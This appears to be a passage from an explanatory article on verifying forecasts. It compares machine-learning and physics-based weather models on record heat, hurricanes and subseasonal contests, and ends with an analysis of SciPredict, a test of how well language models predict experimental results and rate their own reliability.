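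This finding seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' first check, in which HRES still did better after they shifted all the forecasts up and down. The two tests differ in the year, the models and the reference data, and the October study didn't repeat the check. HRES may have a real advantage in information at the shortest lead times. One day ahead, it also had slightly smaller errors than all three competitors on ordinary days. Some of that may be due to using analyses as the reference, because they come from the same system as HRES.

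### What a miss costs

None of these scores reflects how much harm a miss or a false alarm does to the person who uses the forecast. Per 1,000 heat records, HRES misses 263 fewer than Aurora but raises 878 more false alarms. For someone who acts on every forecast as issued, HRES is the better choice only if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true for a city that opens cooling centres before a heatwave.

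That person could also act whenever Aurora's forecast comes within a degree or two of the record. This would catch more records but cause more false alarms. If the models do contain similar information, a well-chosen margin would remove much of the difference between them. Someone who reads the forecast off a phone app won't make that adjustment, so for them it is a real fault that Aurora forecasts so few records.

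Chemists face a similar choice when an AI assistant proposes compounds to test. A false alarm leads to one failed experiment, but a miss means they lose a compound that works, usually without ever knowing it.

### Ensembles on record heat

Unlike a single forecast, an ensemble can express a 20% chance of a record. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, therefore argued that comparing HRES with a model trained to predict the average confuses the type of forecast with its quality. They compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from IFS-ENS and the operational versions of two Google ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2.

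They set the thresholds in advance from ERA5 for 1979 to 2017, separately for each grid cell, month and hour, and scored all forecasts against ECMWF's analyses. They also included a version of IFS-ENS with a standard statistical correction fitted on 2018 and 2019.

| | Brier skill against IFS-ENS | Records observed ÷ records forecast | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
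| GenCast | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| IFS-ENS, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| IFS-ENS | 0% | 1.48 | 39–45% |

The first two columns are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers lead times from half a day to five days. Record heat occurred about 1.5 times as often as IFS-ENS had forecast, and two in five records were hotter than all 50 of its members. This is probably because its members were too similar. At short lead times, their spread was only about two-thirds of the typical error.

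The last column is easy to understand, but it covers only days with records, so it suffers from the forecaster's dilemma. An ensemble with a very wide spread would score a perfect 0%. The corrected version of IFS-ENS does at least as well as the machine-learning ensembles in this column, partly because it forecast nearly 40% more records than occurred. Its Brier skill, which also accounts for false alarms, is clearly lower than theirs.

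During the heatwave of July 2022, London broke its local temperature record for the month on 19 July. Both 12 and 36 hours ahead, every member of IFS-ENS was below the temperature London reached, while GenCast still gave substantial probability to temperatures near it. In Brussels, the machine-learning ensembles at first forecast temperatures that were too high, then corrected this as the day approached. Such cases help readers see how forecasts differ, but researchers choose them because of their outcome.

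The ranking also depended on which dataset the forecasts were scored against. ERA5 had 622,799 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's analyses had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the same forecasts against ERA5, the machine-learning ensembles lost most of their advantage, and IFS-ENS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

The study also scored the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations, defining records from each station's own history. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than that of IFS-ENS at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, when it was daytime over most land. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better at the same lead times. These results support the ranking found by scoring against analyses, although the gains are smaller. About half of the station records still exceeded the forecasts of every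 member of the machine-learning ensembles, compared with 62–63% for IFS-ENS. Part of that shortfall probably comes from comparing a thermometer at one spot with the average over a grid cell.

### Further and further beyond the record

A temperature a tenth of a degree above the old record hardly tests whether a model can go beyond its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore raised the threshold in steps. Each step is one standard deviation of the yearly extremes for that place and month, so steps are larger where extremes vary more from year to year. They scored four machine-learning ensembles and IFS-ENS at each threshold in 2022, counting all cases. They couldn't use climatology as the baseline, because a climatology built from the same history assigns zero probability to anything beyond the record.

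The figures below show how much lower the threshold-weighted CRPS of the four machine-learning ensembles was than that of IFS-ENS, with all forecasts scored against ERA5. Each range runs from the worst of the four ensembles to the best.

| | At the old record | Two steps beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 2–10% | 26–46% |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 34–41% | 20–42% |

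These results are evidence against a general inability to forecast beyond the training range. The results for wind are more mixed. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were 16–19% better than IFS-ENS at the old record, while GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two steps beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than IFS-ENS, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

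The growing advantage for heat needs careful reading, partly because only 28 cases in the whole year were two steps beyond the old heat record, and neighbouring grid cells may have recorded the same heatwave. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the old heat record came from cases in which no record occurred, where it gave a lower probability to a record. In the 28 most extreme cases, its ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than that of IFS-ENS. Avoiding false alarms is part of good forecasting, but someone preparing for the worst heatwaves will want to know that nearly all of the gain at the old record came from it. For cold, by contrast, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS in cases two steps beyond the record was about half that of IFS-ENS.

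IFS-ENS was also easier to beat because it overpredicted extreme heat, giving heat two steps beyond the record 8.3 times as much probability as the observed frequency justified. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few heat records, but they scored against ECMWF's analyses on a finer grid and looked at the old record itself. The thresholds in Van Velthoven's study come from ERA5, whose climate differs from that of IFS-ENS, so part of the penalty on IFS-ENS may reflect that mismatch. With ECMWF's analyses as the reference instead, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than IFS-ENS at the old heat record, but mostly overtook it as the threshold rose.

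### What remains of the physics-based lead

Zhang and colleagues' finding holds up best for the strength of record winds. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid. They chose the records from either ERA5 or ECMWF's analyses and measured the errors against either. For record temperatures, as for ordinary ones, the ranking depended on which dataset they measured the errors against. For wind, HRES had smaller errors than the machine-learning models on observed records, in every combination and at every lead time they tested. But this comparison still selects cases by outcome. In cases where both HRES and a machine-learning model had forecast a wind record, the machine-learning models had smaller errors against ERA5.

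HRES also seems to have differed from an ordinary ensemble member on days of record heat. Wessel and colleagues found that its forecasts on those days were above the IFS-ENS average more than 80% of the time, which they attribute to a single physics-based run not shrinking towards the average. But a randomly chosen member would be above the average only about half the time, even on record days, because its random departure is as likely to be cool as warm. HRES ran on a finer grid than the ensemble in 2022, and a warmer or more detailed model may explain the difference.

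The claim that machine-learning models can't forecast unprecedented weather has held up less well. It was based on single-valued forecasts, and the best machine-learning ensembles have since beaten the leading physics-based ensemble on record heat, under proper scores and against station measurements. The warning against taking a single machine-learning forecast at face value still applies, because Aurora, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather each missed at least 70% of heat records in 2022.

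All this evidence comes from 2018, 2020 and 2022. The main results for ensembles are from 2022, and Wessel and colleagues added a smaller comparison for 2020. Researchers picked these years because forecasts from all the models were available. In the October study, Biegert and colleagues assumed that scores at different places and times were independent when they calculated their margins of error, and they say the true margins are probably wider. Researchers have studied extreme rainfall less than extreme heat, partly because ERA5 records it poorly. It is still unclear whether any score can fairly judge single-valued forecasts of extremes, because each of the three scores in the October study favours one kind of model or leaves out part of what users need.

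## How did weather services decide how far to rely on machine-learning models?

While researchers argued over how to score forecasts of record heat, forecasters had to decide every day which model to trust. Weather services had procedures for testing models long before 2022, because they regularly upgrade their physics-based models and need to know whether each upgrade helps. They put the machine-learning models through much the same checks.

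### Shared rules and a fixed yardstick

Two centres' scores aren't comparable if one averages over Europe on a fine grid and the other over the whole globe on a coarse one. WMO therefore prescribes which variables, regions and lead times the large forecasting centres should score, on which grid and with which formulas. Each centre calculates its own scores and sends them to a lead centre at ECMWF, which publishes them side by side. Haiden and Chevallier's yearly summary links to this comparison, which shows how ECMWF ranks.

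One of the headline scores ECMWF uses to track its progress counts how often a temperature forecast goes badly wrong. Such failures became about 10% rarer in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics after the November 2024 upgrade. A fall like that could also come from a year of more predictable weather. ECMWF allows for this by comparing its forecasts with those from the old model version behind ERA5, which doesn't change. More predictable weather improves both sets of forecasts and leaves the gap between them about the same.

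To judge a change to its forecast model, ECMWF runs the old and new versions over the same dates and shows the results on a scorecard, a grid with a row for each variable and a column for each lead time. Colours mark where the new version is better or worse, and whether the difference is bigger than chance would explain. Readers can then see declines in accuracy that an overall average would hide.

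A Technical Advisory Committee of representatives from ECMWF's member states reviews the centre's yearly results. In October 2025 the committee congratulated the centre on its growing lead in upper-air forecasts, but noted that other centres did better on some surface weather, particularly rain in the first few days of the forecast.

### From developers' claims to daily forecasts

The first comparisons of machine-learning models with HRES came from the models' developers. Huawei's researchers reported lower errors for Pangu-Weather, and in 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast did better than HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. The developers ran these tests on past years and mostly started their models from ERA5. A weather service can't start its live forecasts from ERA5, because the data appear about five days late.

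Zied Ben-Bouallègue and colleagues at ECMWF removed this difference by starting Pangu-Weather from the same operational analyses as the IFS. They scored both models against later analyses and weather station observations. In *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2024), they reported that the two were about equally accurate, even for extremes. But Pangu-Weather's forecasts were too smooth, their bias grew with lead time, and their tropical cyclones were too weak.

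ECMWF was by then building its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). It tested the AIFS for 18 months before launch, according to *Europe's New AI Weather Forecasting Model Up to 20% More Accurate*. The single-forecast version went into operation on 25 February 2025, and the ensemble of 51 forecasts followed on 1 July. At the February launch, ECMWF (2025) announced gains of up to 20% and said that the AIFS would run alongside the IFS.

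The "up to 20%" figure is the best of many results. In the yearly evaluation, Haiden and Chevallier found that errors typically fell by 5–15% for forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, so a five-day forecast was as good as an IFS forecast for four or four and a half days ahead. The AIFS also located tropical cyclones much more accurately but made them too weak, the same fault that Ben-Bouallègue's team had found in Pangu-Weather.

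The evaluation also explains why ECMWF kept both systems. The AIFS starts from analyses that the physics-based IFS produces, and its grid spacing is 31 kilometres, compared with 9 kilometres for the IFS. ECMWF still calls the IFS indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the ocean and land.

ECMWF's evaluators kept looking for faults after the launch. Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, showed colleagues a two-day forecast of storm Éowyn, which hit Ireland in January 2025. The AIFS located the strongest wind more accurately than the IFS but made it much weaker, at 33 metres per second against 46. The ensemble version of the AIFS also produced spurious snow, and strange patterns over warm mountains after day ten. ECMWF lists these faults on a public page, as it does for the IFS. It can also fix some of them. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned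 weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes how adding network layers that keep the output within physical limits substantially improved rain forecasts.

Weather services still needed to score machine-learning models after adopting them, because a model's skill could decline. The Technical Advisory Committee noted in October 2025 that the AIFS, like several other machine-learning models, had lost a little skill over the previous twelve months.

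### How the National Hurricane Center keeps score

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and strongest wind of each tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, at set times up to five days ahead. After each season, the centre uses all the available data to reconstruct every storm's path and strength, and scores its forecasts against this record, called the best track. The National Hurricane Center (2026) publishes the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts going back to 1970.

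Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, set out the rules for scoring forecasts from the 2025 season. If the centre issued a special advisory between scheduled forecasts, they still scored the original forecast. They also scored models only on the output forecasters had in time. The American global model's midday run, for example, finishes about an hour after the centre's midday forecast goes out, so they scored the previous run, shifted to match the storm's latest position.

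They also compared models only on identical sets of forecasts, and left out any model that was missing more than a third of the time. Restricting the sample changed the official forecast's average track error five days ahead in the Atlantic from 162.0 nautical miles over all 64 forecasts to 168.5 over the 59 used to compare it with other models. Google DeepMind's model wasn't yet available for the season's first two storms.

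The baseline for track forecasts is CLIPER5, a statistical model that combines persistence (the storm's current motion) with climatology (how Atlantic storms moved between 1931 and 2004). It uses no information about the surrounding atmosphere. A similar model for wind speed, Decay-SHIFOR5, also weakens the storm when its predicted path crosses land. Both run on the storm data that forecasters had at the time. CLIPER5 has substantially lower errors when it starts from the best track, but forecasters don't have the best track when they make a forecast.

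The 2025 Atlantic season shows how much a baseline can change the verdict. These are the average errors in wind speed two days ahead, in knots:

| | 2020–24 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 10.0 | 13.7 | +37% |
| Baseline | 16.5 | 23.1 | +40% |
| Skill of the official forecast | 39.4% | 40.7% | |

The official forecasts had large errors that year, but the baseline did even worse because an unusually large share of the forecasts covered storms that strengthened very quickly. The official forecast's skill therefore rose slightly. A US law on government performance also requires the centre to report its raw error against a yearly target. The centre missed that year's target of 10 knots, although its skill was close to a record high.

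Some critics have argued that these baselines measure difficulty badly and that an average of several models would be fairer. The centre checked the baselines for 1990–2009. CLIPER5's yearly errors explained 67% of the variation in the official track errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead. For wind speed, the baseline explained 50–69%. Cangialosi and colleagues conclude that the baselines are imperfect but suitable for a whole season, and probably less useful for a single storm.

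### Google DeepMind's first two seasons

The centre's forecasters first used AI models in real time in 2025. The table gives average errors from that season's verification. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.85 km each) and wind speed errors are in knots (nautical miles per hour). The DeepMind forecast is the average of an ensemble.

| | Baseline | ECMWF physics-based model | Official forecast | Google DeepMind | Forecasts |
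|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Track, Atlantic** | | | | | |
| 2 days ahead | 191.0 | 65.2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 |
| 3 days | 293.5 | 102.7 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 |
| 5 days | 428.8 | 174.5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 |
| **Track, eastern Pacific** | | | | | |
| 2 days | 149.0 | 54.0 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
| 3 days | 230.9 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| 5 days | 403.7 | 136.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |
| **Wind speed, Atlantic** | | | | | |
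| 2 days | 22.9 | 24.3 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 137 |
| 5 days | 37.3 | 35.3 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 59 |
| **Wind speed, eastern Pacific** | | | | | |
| 2 days | 16.8 | 18.6 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 116 |
| 5 days | 24.3 | 26.0 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's track error was 16% lower than the official forecast's two days ahead, but that lead was gone by day five. In the eastern Pacific, its error was 22% lower five days ahead. The official forecasters could consult DeepMind's forecast when it reached them in time, so the official figures partly measure what human forecasters achieve with the model's help.

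DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official forecast for hurricane wind speed in the Atlantic but worse in the eastern Pacific, by 18% at five days. It was still far more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based model, which has hardly any skill at predicting hurricane strength.

These figures allow a rough check on the developers' claims. Google reported that its cyclone model, WeatherNext Cyclones, gained an average of a day or more in lead time over leading operational models in tests on storms from 2023 to 2025, according to the abstract reprinted in Human Progress' *AI Extends Lead Time for Global Tropical Cyclone Forecasts*. In the official Atlantic figures, DeepMind's track error three days ahead (66.5) nearly equals that of ECMWF's physics-based model two days ahead (65.2), a gain of about one day. At five days there is almost no gain. In the eastern Pacific, the gain is more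 than a day at both three and five days.

ECMWF's AIFS isn't in the official comparison. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in 2025 it also had lower track errors than the official forecast but showed no skill in predicting wind speed. Google trained its cyclone model on a database of past storms as well as on global analyses, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the two models. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a statistical correction for the AIFS. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that the correction cut intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. So far it applies only to the single forecast, but hurricane forecasters rely more on the ensemble.

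Lowry also gives the 2026 figures up to 6 September, which James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, compiled for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track errors were lower than those of every other publicly available model and up to 30% lower than the official forecast's at five days. Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. The best wind forecasts came from HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects each for its recent errors. These results are preliminary because the centre finalises its best tracks only after the season.

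Emergency managers also care how much a forecast changes from one issue to the next, which average error leaves out but the centre does measure. A forecast that swings from one side of an island to the other every six hours is hard to act on, even if it is closer to the truth on average. Murphy would have put this under value. The centre's forecasters adjust their track gradually and accept slightly larger errors as a result. In September 2026, DeepMind had by far the lowest track errors for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii, but its early forecasts shifted far more than the official ones.

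### What can one hurricane prove?

Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, on the Florida panhandle, as a Category 2 storm on 9 October 2026. The physics-based ensembles had mostly forecast a weaker, slower storm making landfall further west, nearer Louisiana or Mississippi. The machine-learning ensembles had favoured a stronger, faster storm heading for Alabama or Florida.

*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports an analysis by HurriLab, a company founded by a former science chief of the National Hurricane Center. HurriLab used the fair energy score, which extends the fair CRPS from a single quantity to a position on a map. DeepMind's ensembles scored best at every lead time. The machine-learning ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service came next, and the two physics-based ensembles were far behind, with track errors more than double the five-year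 average. Three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles predicted it at least 24 hours too late.

All of these forecasts were recorded before Isaias arrived, so nobody could have tuned a model to fit the storm. Isaias is therefore good evidence that machine-learning ensembles can predict a difficult track when the physics-based ones fail. It also gives the developers of the physics-based models a specific error to investigate.

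The result for Isaias is weak evidence of how much better DeepMind's model usually is. The models issued many forecasts for the storm, but an error in a model's steering winds will recur from one forecast to the next, so the forecasts amount to little more than one case. If two models were equally good, each would have about a 50% chance of beating the other on a single storm. The chance of a given model winning on at least 10 of 13 storms, the total in the Atlantic in 2025, would be about 5%.

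The gap between DeepMind's track forecasts and the official ones also varies. For Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025, NOAA found DeepMind's forecasts only comparable to the official ones or slightly better. People heard about the Isaias forecasts because of how they turned out, which is the selection problem behind the forecaster's dilemma. The case for relying on DeepMind's tracks comes mainly from the two seasons of figures, and Isaias adds one storm to that evidence.

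### A contest with forecasts filed in advance

Prospective scoring means scoring predictions that were recorded before the outcome was known. Weather services do this every day, but most published comparisons of machine-learning models use past years. A developer who has tried many versions of a model on 2020 may pick the one that happens to suit that year, even if it was never in the training data. Prospective scoring prevents this because developers can't test versions on weather that hasn't happened yet.

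In August 2025 ECMWF opened the AI Weather Quest, a public contest in forecasting three and four weeks ahead. Each week, teams forecast temperature, rain and air pressure for days 19–25 and 26–32. For every point on the globe, they assign a probability to each of five categories, from much lower than usual to much higher, that each cover a fifth of past outcomes for that time of year. ECMWF scores pressure everywhere, but temperature and rain only over land.

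ECMWF's *Evaluation System* sets out rules that close several loopholes. To appear in a season's ranking, a team must submit a forecast from the same model every week for 13 weeks, so it can't skip difficult weeks. Models that drop out stay visible on the site. ECMWF publishes all the forecasts, along with the code and data for scoring them. Physics-based models from national centres appear in the tables without a rank.

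The score resembles the Brier score, but it adds up squared errors for the chance of landing in the lowest category, in the lowest two, and so on. ECMWF then turns the total into a skill score against climatology, which gives each category 20%. Even good forecasts get low skill scores at this range. Suppose a forecaster gives the five categories 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, from coldest to warmest, and these probabilities are exactly right. The expected penalty is 0.735, and climatology's is 0.80, so the skill is only about 0.08. Yet the forecast gives an unusually warm week three times the chance of an unusually cold one, which is information an energy company could use.

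Only seven of the 18 teams that submitted every week in winter 2025–26 beat climatology, which here means forecasting 20% for every outcome, according to ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026). MicroEnsemble, a team with members from Microsoft and several universities, won both the autumn and winter seasons. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that in autumn the team ranked first for every variable and lead time, ahead of the physics-based models of six national and international centres.

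The winning entry doesn't replace a physics-based model. It takes ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and corrects them with machine learning. Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, who was second or third that winter depending on the lead time, also started from ECMWF's forecasts. He calculated the chance of each category twice, once with category boundaries from the ECMWF model's own forecasts of past years and once with boundaries from ERA5, and blended the two results. In the ERA5 version he also corrected temperature and pressure, but not rain, for recent errors. He trained no model at all. The table shows the skill of his forecasts against climatology, beside that of the physics-based model he started from:

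| Winter 2025–26 | Peng, days 19–25 | ECMWF model, days 19–25 | Peng, days 26–32 | ECMWF model, days 26–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Rain | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |
| Air pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

For rain in days 19–25, this simple method had five times the skill of the ECMWF model it started from. This supports Rasp and colleagues' view that a machine-learning model should have to beat corrected physics-based forecasts. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) found that the best purely data-driven model, a version of the AIFS, beat ECMWF's physics-based model significantly only for rain. MicroEnsemble's model beat it for all three variables.

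The number of models with positive skill has since grown, and Talib and colleagues took the early growth as a sign that teams were improving their systems. In August 2026 a member of the contest's advisory board asked how much of it came from new entrants. ECMWF recounted and found that the number of skilful models among regular participants had stayed fairly stable (*Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results*, 2026). Most of the growth came from new models. Scores were also particularly high during El Niño or La Niña conditions and some recent heatwaves, so part of the improvement may reflect weather that was easier to forecast.

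ECMWF organises the contest, supplies the observations and enters its own models. It publishes the code and data, so others can check its calculations. But it chose to score the forecasts against early ERA5 data, and earlier comparisons showed how much that choice can favour models trained on ERA5. ECMWF also compares the forecasts with other datasets, though those results don't count towards the rankings.

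A live contest can be part of how a weather service adopts a model, as with one of ECMWF's own entries in the Quest. ECMWF researchers built AIFS-SUBS, a version of the AIFS for forecasts two to six weeks ahead. Skill at this range depends on a few kinds of event, such as sudden warmings high above the pole, which occur only a handful of times a year. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, therefore kept five years, 2007 to 2011, out of the training data for testing, although including them would probably have improved the model. Over those years it roughly matched ECMWF's physics-based model. A companion version, trained on ERA5 alone, then competed in the Quest and scored slightly higher than the physics-based model over the first six months.

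On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) that it had begun running the model in real time, with public charts, but still labelled it experimental. Forecasters can watch how the model behaves before anyone has to depend on it.

### A joint test of both kinds of model

The hurricane figures cover two ocean basins and the Quest covers weeks three and four, so neither is much help in judging next-day rain forecasts for Nairobi. Members of the broader Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP) plan to run physics-based and machine-learning models on one shared global dataset, with no overlap between training and test data. WMO says the planned checks include physical consistency, extremes and tropical cyclones as well as the usual scores. It expects the work to inform its future verification standards, and the project's members planned to start publishing results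 in June 2026.

The project will focus especially on Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions, which global studies often neglect. Most of the gains described so far are averages over the globe or the northern hemisphere, so a weather service in Kenya can't tell from them whether a new model will forecast its rainy season better than the old one.

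## Do AI systems know when their scientific predictions are reliable?

People can look up how often it rained after forecasts of a 70% chance of rain, but a chemist whose AI assistant is "very confident" about a reaction usually has no such record. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) set out to create one in *SciPredict*. They had 15 language models predict the results of 405 real experiments and rate how much to trust each prediction, and they gave human experts the same questions.

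The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and the experts about 20%. The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought a result was impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was very predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

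### How the test works

Most of the team works at Scale AI, a company that supplies training and test data to AI developers. Specialists chose experiments from papers published after 31 March 2025, a cutoff meant to keep the answers out of the models' training data. Half the questions are about biology, a quarter about physics and a quarter about chemistry. Each question describes the experiment and what the researchers measured. The models had no web search, so they couldn't look up the papers.

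The questions come in three formats:

- **Multiple choice** (162 questions). In one experiment, researchers gave food puzzles to two species of capuchin monkey and recorded how closely the animals tolerated one another while feeding. The correct option was that white-faced capuchins would score lowest on both tolerance and puzzle-solving.
- **Written answer** (131 questions). A language model checks the answer against criteria that specialists wrote. A question about how mice lose a learned fear has seven criteria, and only an answer that meets all seven counts as right.
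- **Number** (112 questions). The answer has to fall within a range that specialists set to allow for measurement error.

Gemini 3 Pro graded the written answers, including its own. The team repeated the grading with GPT-5.2 and found no significant difference.

### What would a guesser score?

Sehwag and colleagues compare the models with experts but not with any simpler method. These are the shares of right answers when nobody had extra background information:

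| | Multiple choice | Written answer | Number | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 36% | 22% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 34% | 18% | 14% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 29% | 17% | 13% | 21% |
| Human experts | 27% | 22% | 9% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 22% | 11% | 9% | 15% |

The multiple-choice questions have three or four options, so a guesser would get between 25% and 33% right. The experts' 27% is no better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro has a skill of 0.15 against a guesser if every question has four options, but only 0.04 if every question has three. Some questions may have several correct options, which would make guessing harder. Someone who guessed on these questions and left the others blank would get 10–13% overall, not far below the weakest model. When the team asked for written answers without giving options, nearly all the models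 did worse.

For the numerical questions, the natural baseline is persistence, meaning the result of the most similar earlier experiment. One expert used it on a question about a ratio that describes how the number of protons varies between collisions of gold nuclei. The expert recalled that an earlier run of the same experiment had given about 0.4 and answered 0.4, which just fell within the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40. Close answers get no credit, so 0.41 would have been as wrong as 4. A weather verifier would ask for a range of values and score it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

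The experts are also a weaker baseline than they seem. Three-quarters had doctorates, and the team matched them to questions by field, but the matching table lists zoology among the specialities of the quantum physics experts. The published counts suggest only one expert answered each question. In chemistry, the experts got 9 of 102 questions right (9%), compared with 26% for Gemini 3 Pro. This gap accounts for almost all of the model's overall lead. In physics, Gemini 3 Pro and the experts both scored 26%.

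With 405 questions, the luck of which questions are in the test can easily move a score of 20% by four points in either direction. The paper's margins of error are smaller because they measure only how much a model's score changed when it answered the same questions three times.

### What do the ratings show?

For each question, models and experts gave several ratings from 1 to 5, including their confidence in their own answer and how feasible it was to predict the result without doing the experiment (the predictability rating). The table shows how often answers with each rating were right, with the number of answers in brackets. A dash means two answers or fewer.

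| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, predictability | 3% (65) | 6% (135) | 12% (49) | 27% (107) | 76% (49) |
| Experts, confidence | 12% (50) | 13% (96) | 17% (92) | 29% (147) | 30% (20) |
| GPT-5.2, confidence | – | 8% (83) | – | 24% (318) | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro, confidence | – | – | – | 25% (234) | 26% (171) |

The 76% in the top row rose to 80% in a second round, when the experts also had a list of relevant background facts.

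Sehwag and colleagues say that the experts are well calibrated and the models are not. In forecast verification terms, the experts' predictability ratings have resolution, because they separate the questions the experts would get right from those they would get wrong. Nobody can check whether the ratings are calibrated, because a rating of 4 doesn't stand for any particular probability. That also means no proper score applies to them, and the test doesn't reward a model for rating itself honestly.

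Plotting the ratings from 1 to 5 on a reliability diagram requires converting them to probabilities, for example 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With that conversion, Gemini 3 Pro's two dots would be at forecast probabilities of 70% and 90%, but at observed frequencies of only 25% and 26%. The line between them would be almost flat and far below the diagonal, which is the pattern of a very overconfident forecaster with no resolution. Its Brier score would be 0.48, worse than the 0.19 from forecasting 25% every time. The experts' confidence ratings would score 0.27, also worse than a constant forecast, which would score 0.16.

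The choice of numbers for the ratings doesn't matter if each rating is replaced by how often answers with that rating were right. The table below shows the resulting Brier skill, calculated from the published counts, relative to always forecasting the overall accuracy of the same model (or of the experts). The last column shows the skill from knowing only whether the question was multiple choice, written or numerical.

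| | Predictability rating | Confidence rating | Question format alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Uninformative ratings would score up to about 0.01 by chance. GPT-5.2 scored higher, so its confidence was slightly informative, which doesn't show in the average over all the models. But its confidence was no more informative than the question format, and it gave much lower confidence ratings to numerical questions, which are the hardest. GPT-5.2 is like the forecaster who knew only which site was wet and which was dry. The experts' confidence ratings are no better. Their predictability ratings are the only ones in the table that give much information about individual experiments.

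### Why did the experts' two ratings differ so much?

Oddly, experts could tell which results were predictable but not which of their own answers were right. The difference may come from how the team collected the ratings. In a published example, the expert answered and rated their confidence, did both again after reading the background facts, and rated predictability last. The same expert cited particular figures in earlier papers, so at least some experts seem to have consulted the literature, which the models couldn't do. If an expert came across the paper behind a question, both the answer and the predictability rating would have been more accurate.

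That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did better on questions that experts had rated as more predictable, and the models had no way to look anything up. The experts' ratings must therefore contain some information about which results follow from existing knowledge. How much is uncertain, partly because the top group has only 49 questions, so the true rate behind the 76% could be anywhere from about 63% to 88%.

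The ratings would still be useful in a laboratory. The 49 questions in the top group make up 12% of the test but include 37 of the experts' 82 right answers. A laboratory choosing which experiments to skip could start with this group, although about one in four of the predictions in it would be wrong.

### Could recalibration help?

Recalibrating Gemini 3 Pro would turn both of its usual ratings into "about 25%". Its high confidence would no longer mislead users, but they still couldn't tell which predictions to trust. GPT-5.2's ratings would become 8% and 24%, which is hardly enough to decide whether to run an experiment.

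When Sehwag and colleagues gave the models background facts that specialists had collected, accuracy rose by about three percentage points on average. The models did better with the full list than with only the facts they didn't already know, so reminding them of known facts also helped. Most models did worse when they first wrote their own background notes than when they had none. The models' confidence hardly changed when they got the specialists' facts. In weather forecasting, by contrast, better observations of the starting state should narrow the spread of an ensemble, because the starting state is less uncertain.

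Other signals might provide resolution. The team used the models' written ratings, partly because many companies don't give outsiders access to the probabilities a model calculates for each word. Those probabilities might contain information missing from the written ratings. Researchers could also run a model many times on the same question and treat its answers as an ensemble. An answer given in 45 of 50 runs may deserve more trust than one given in only 20, though researchers would have to check this against results. They could also use the experts' predictability ratings to filter the models' predictions.

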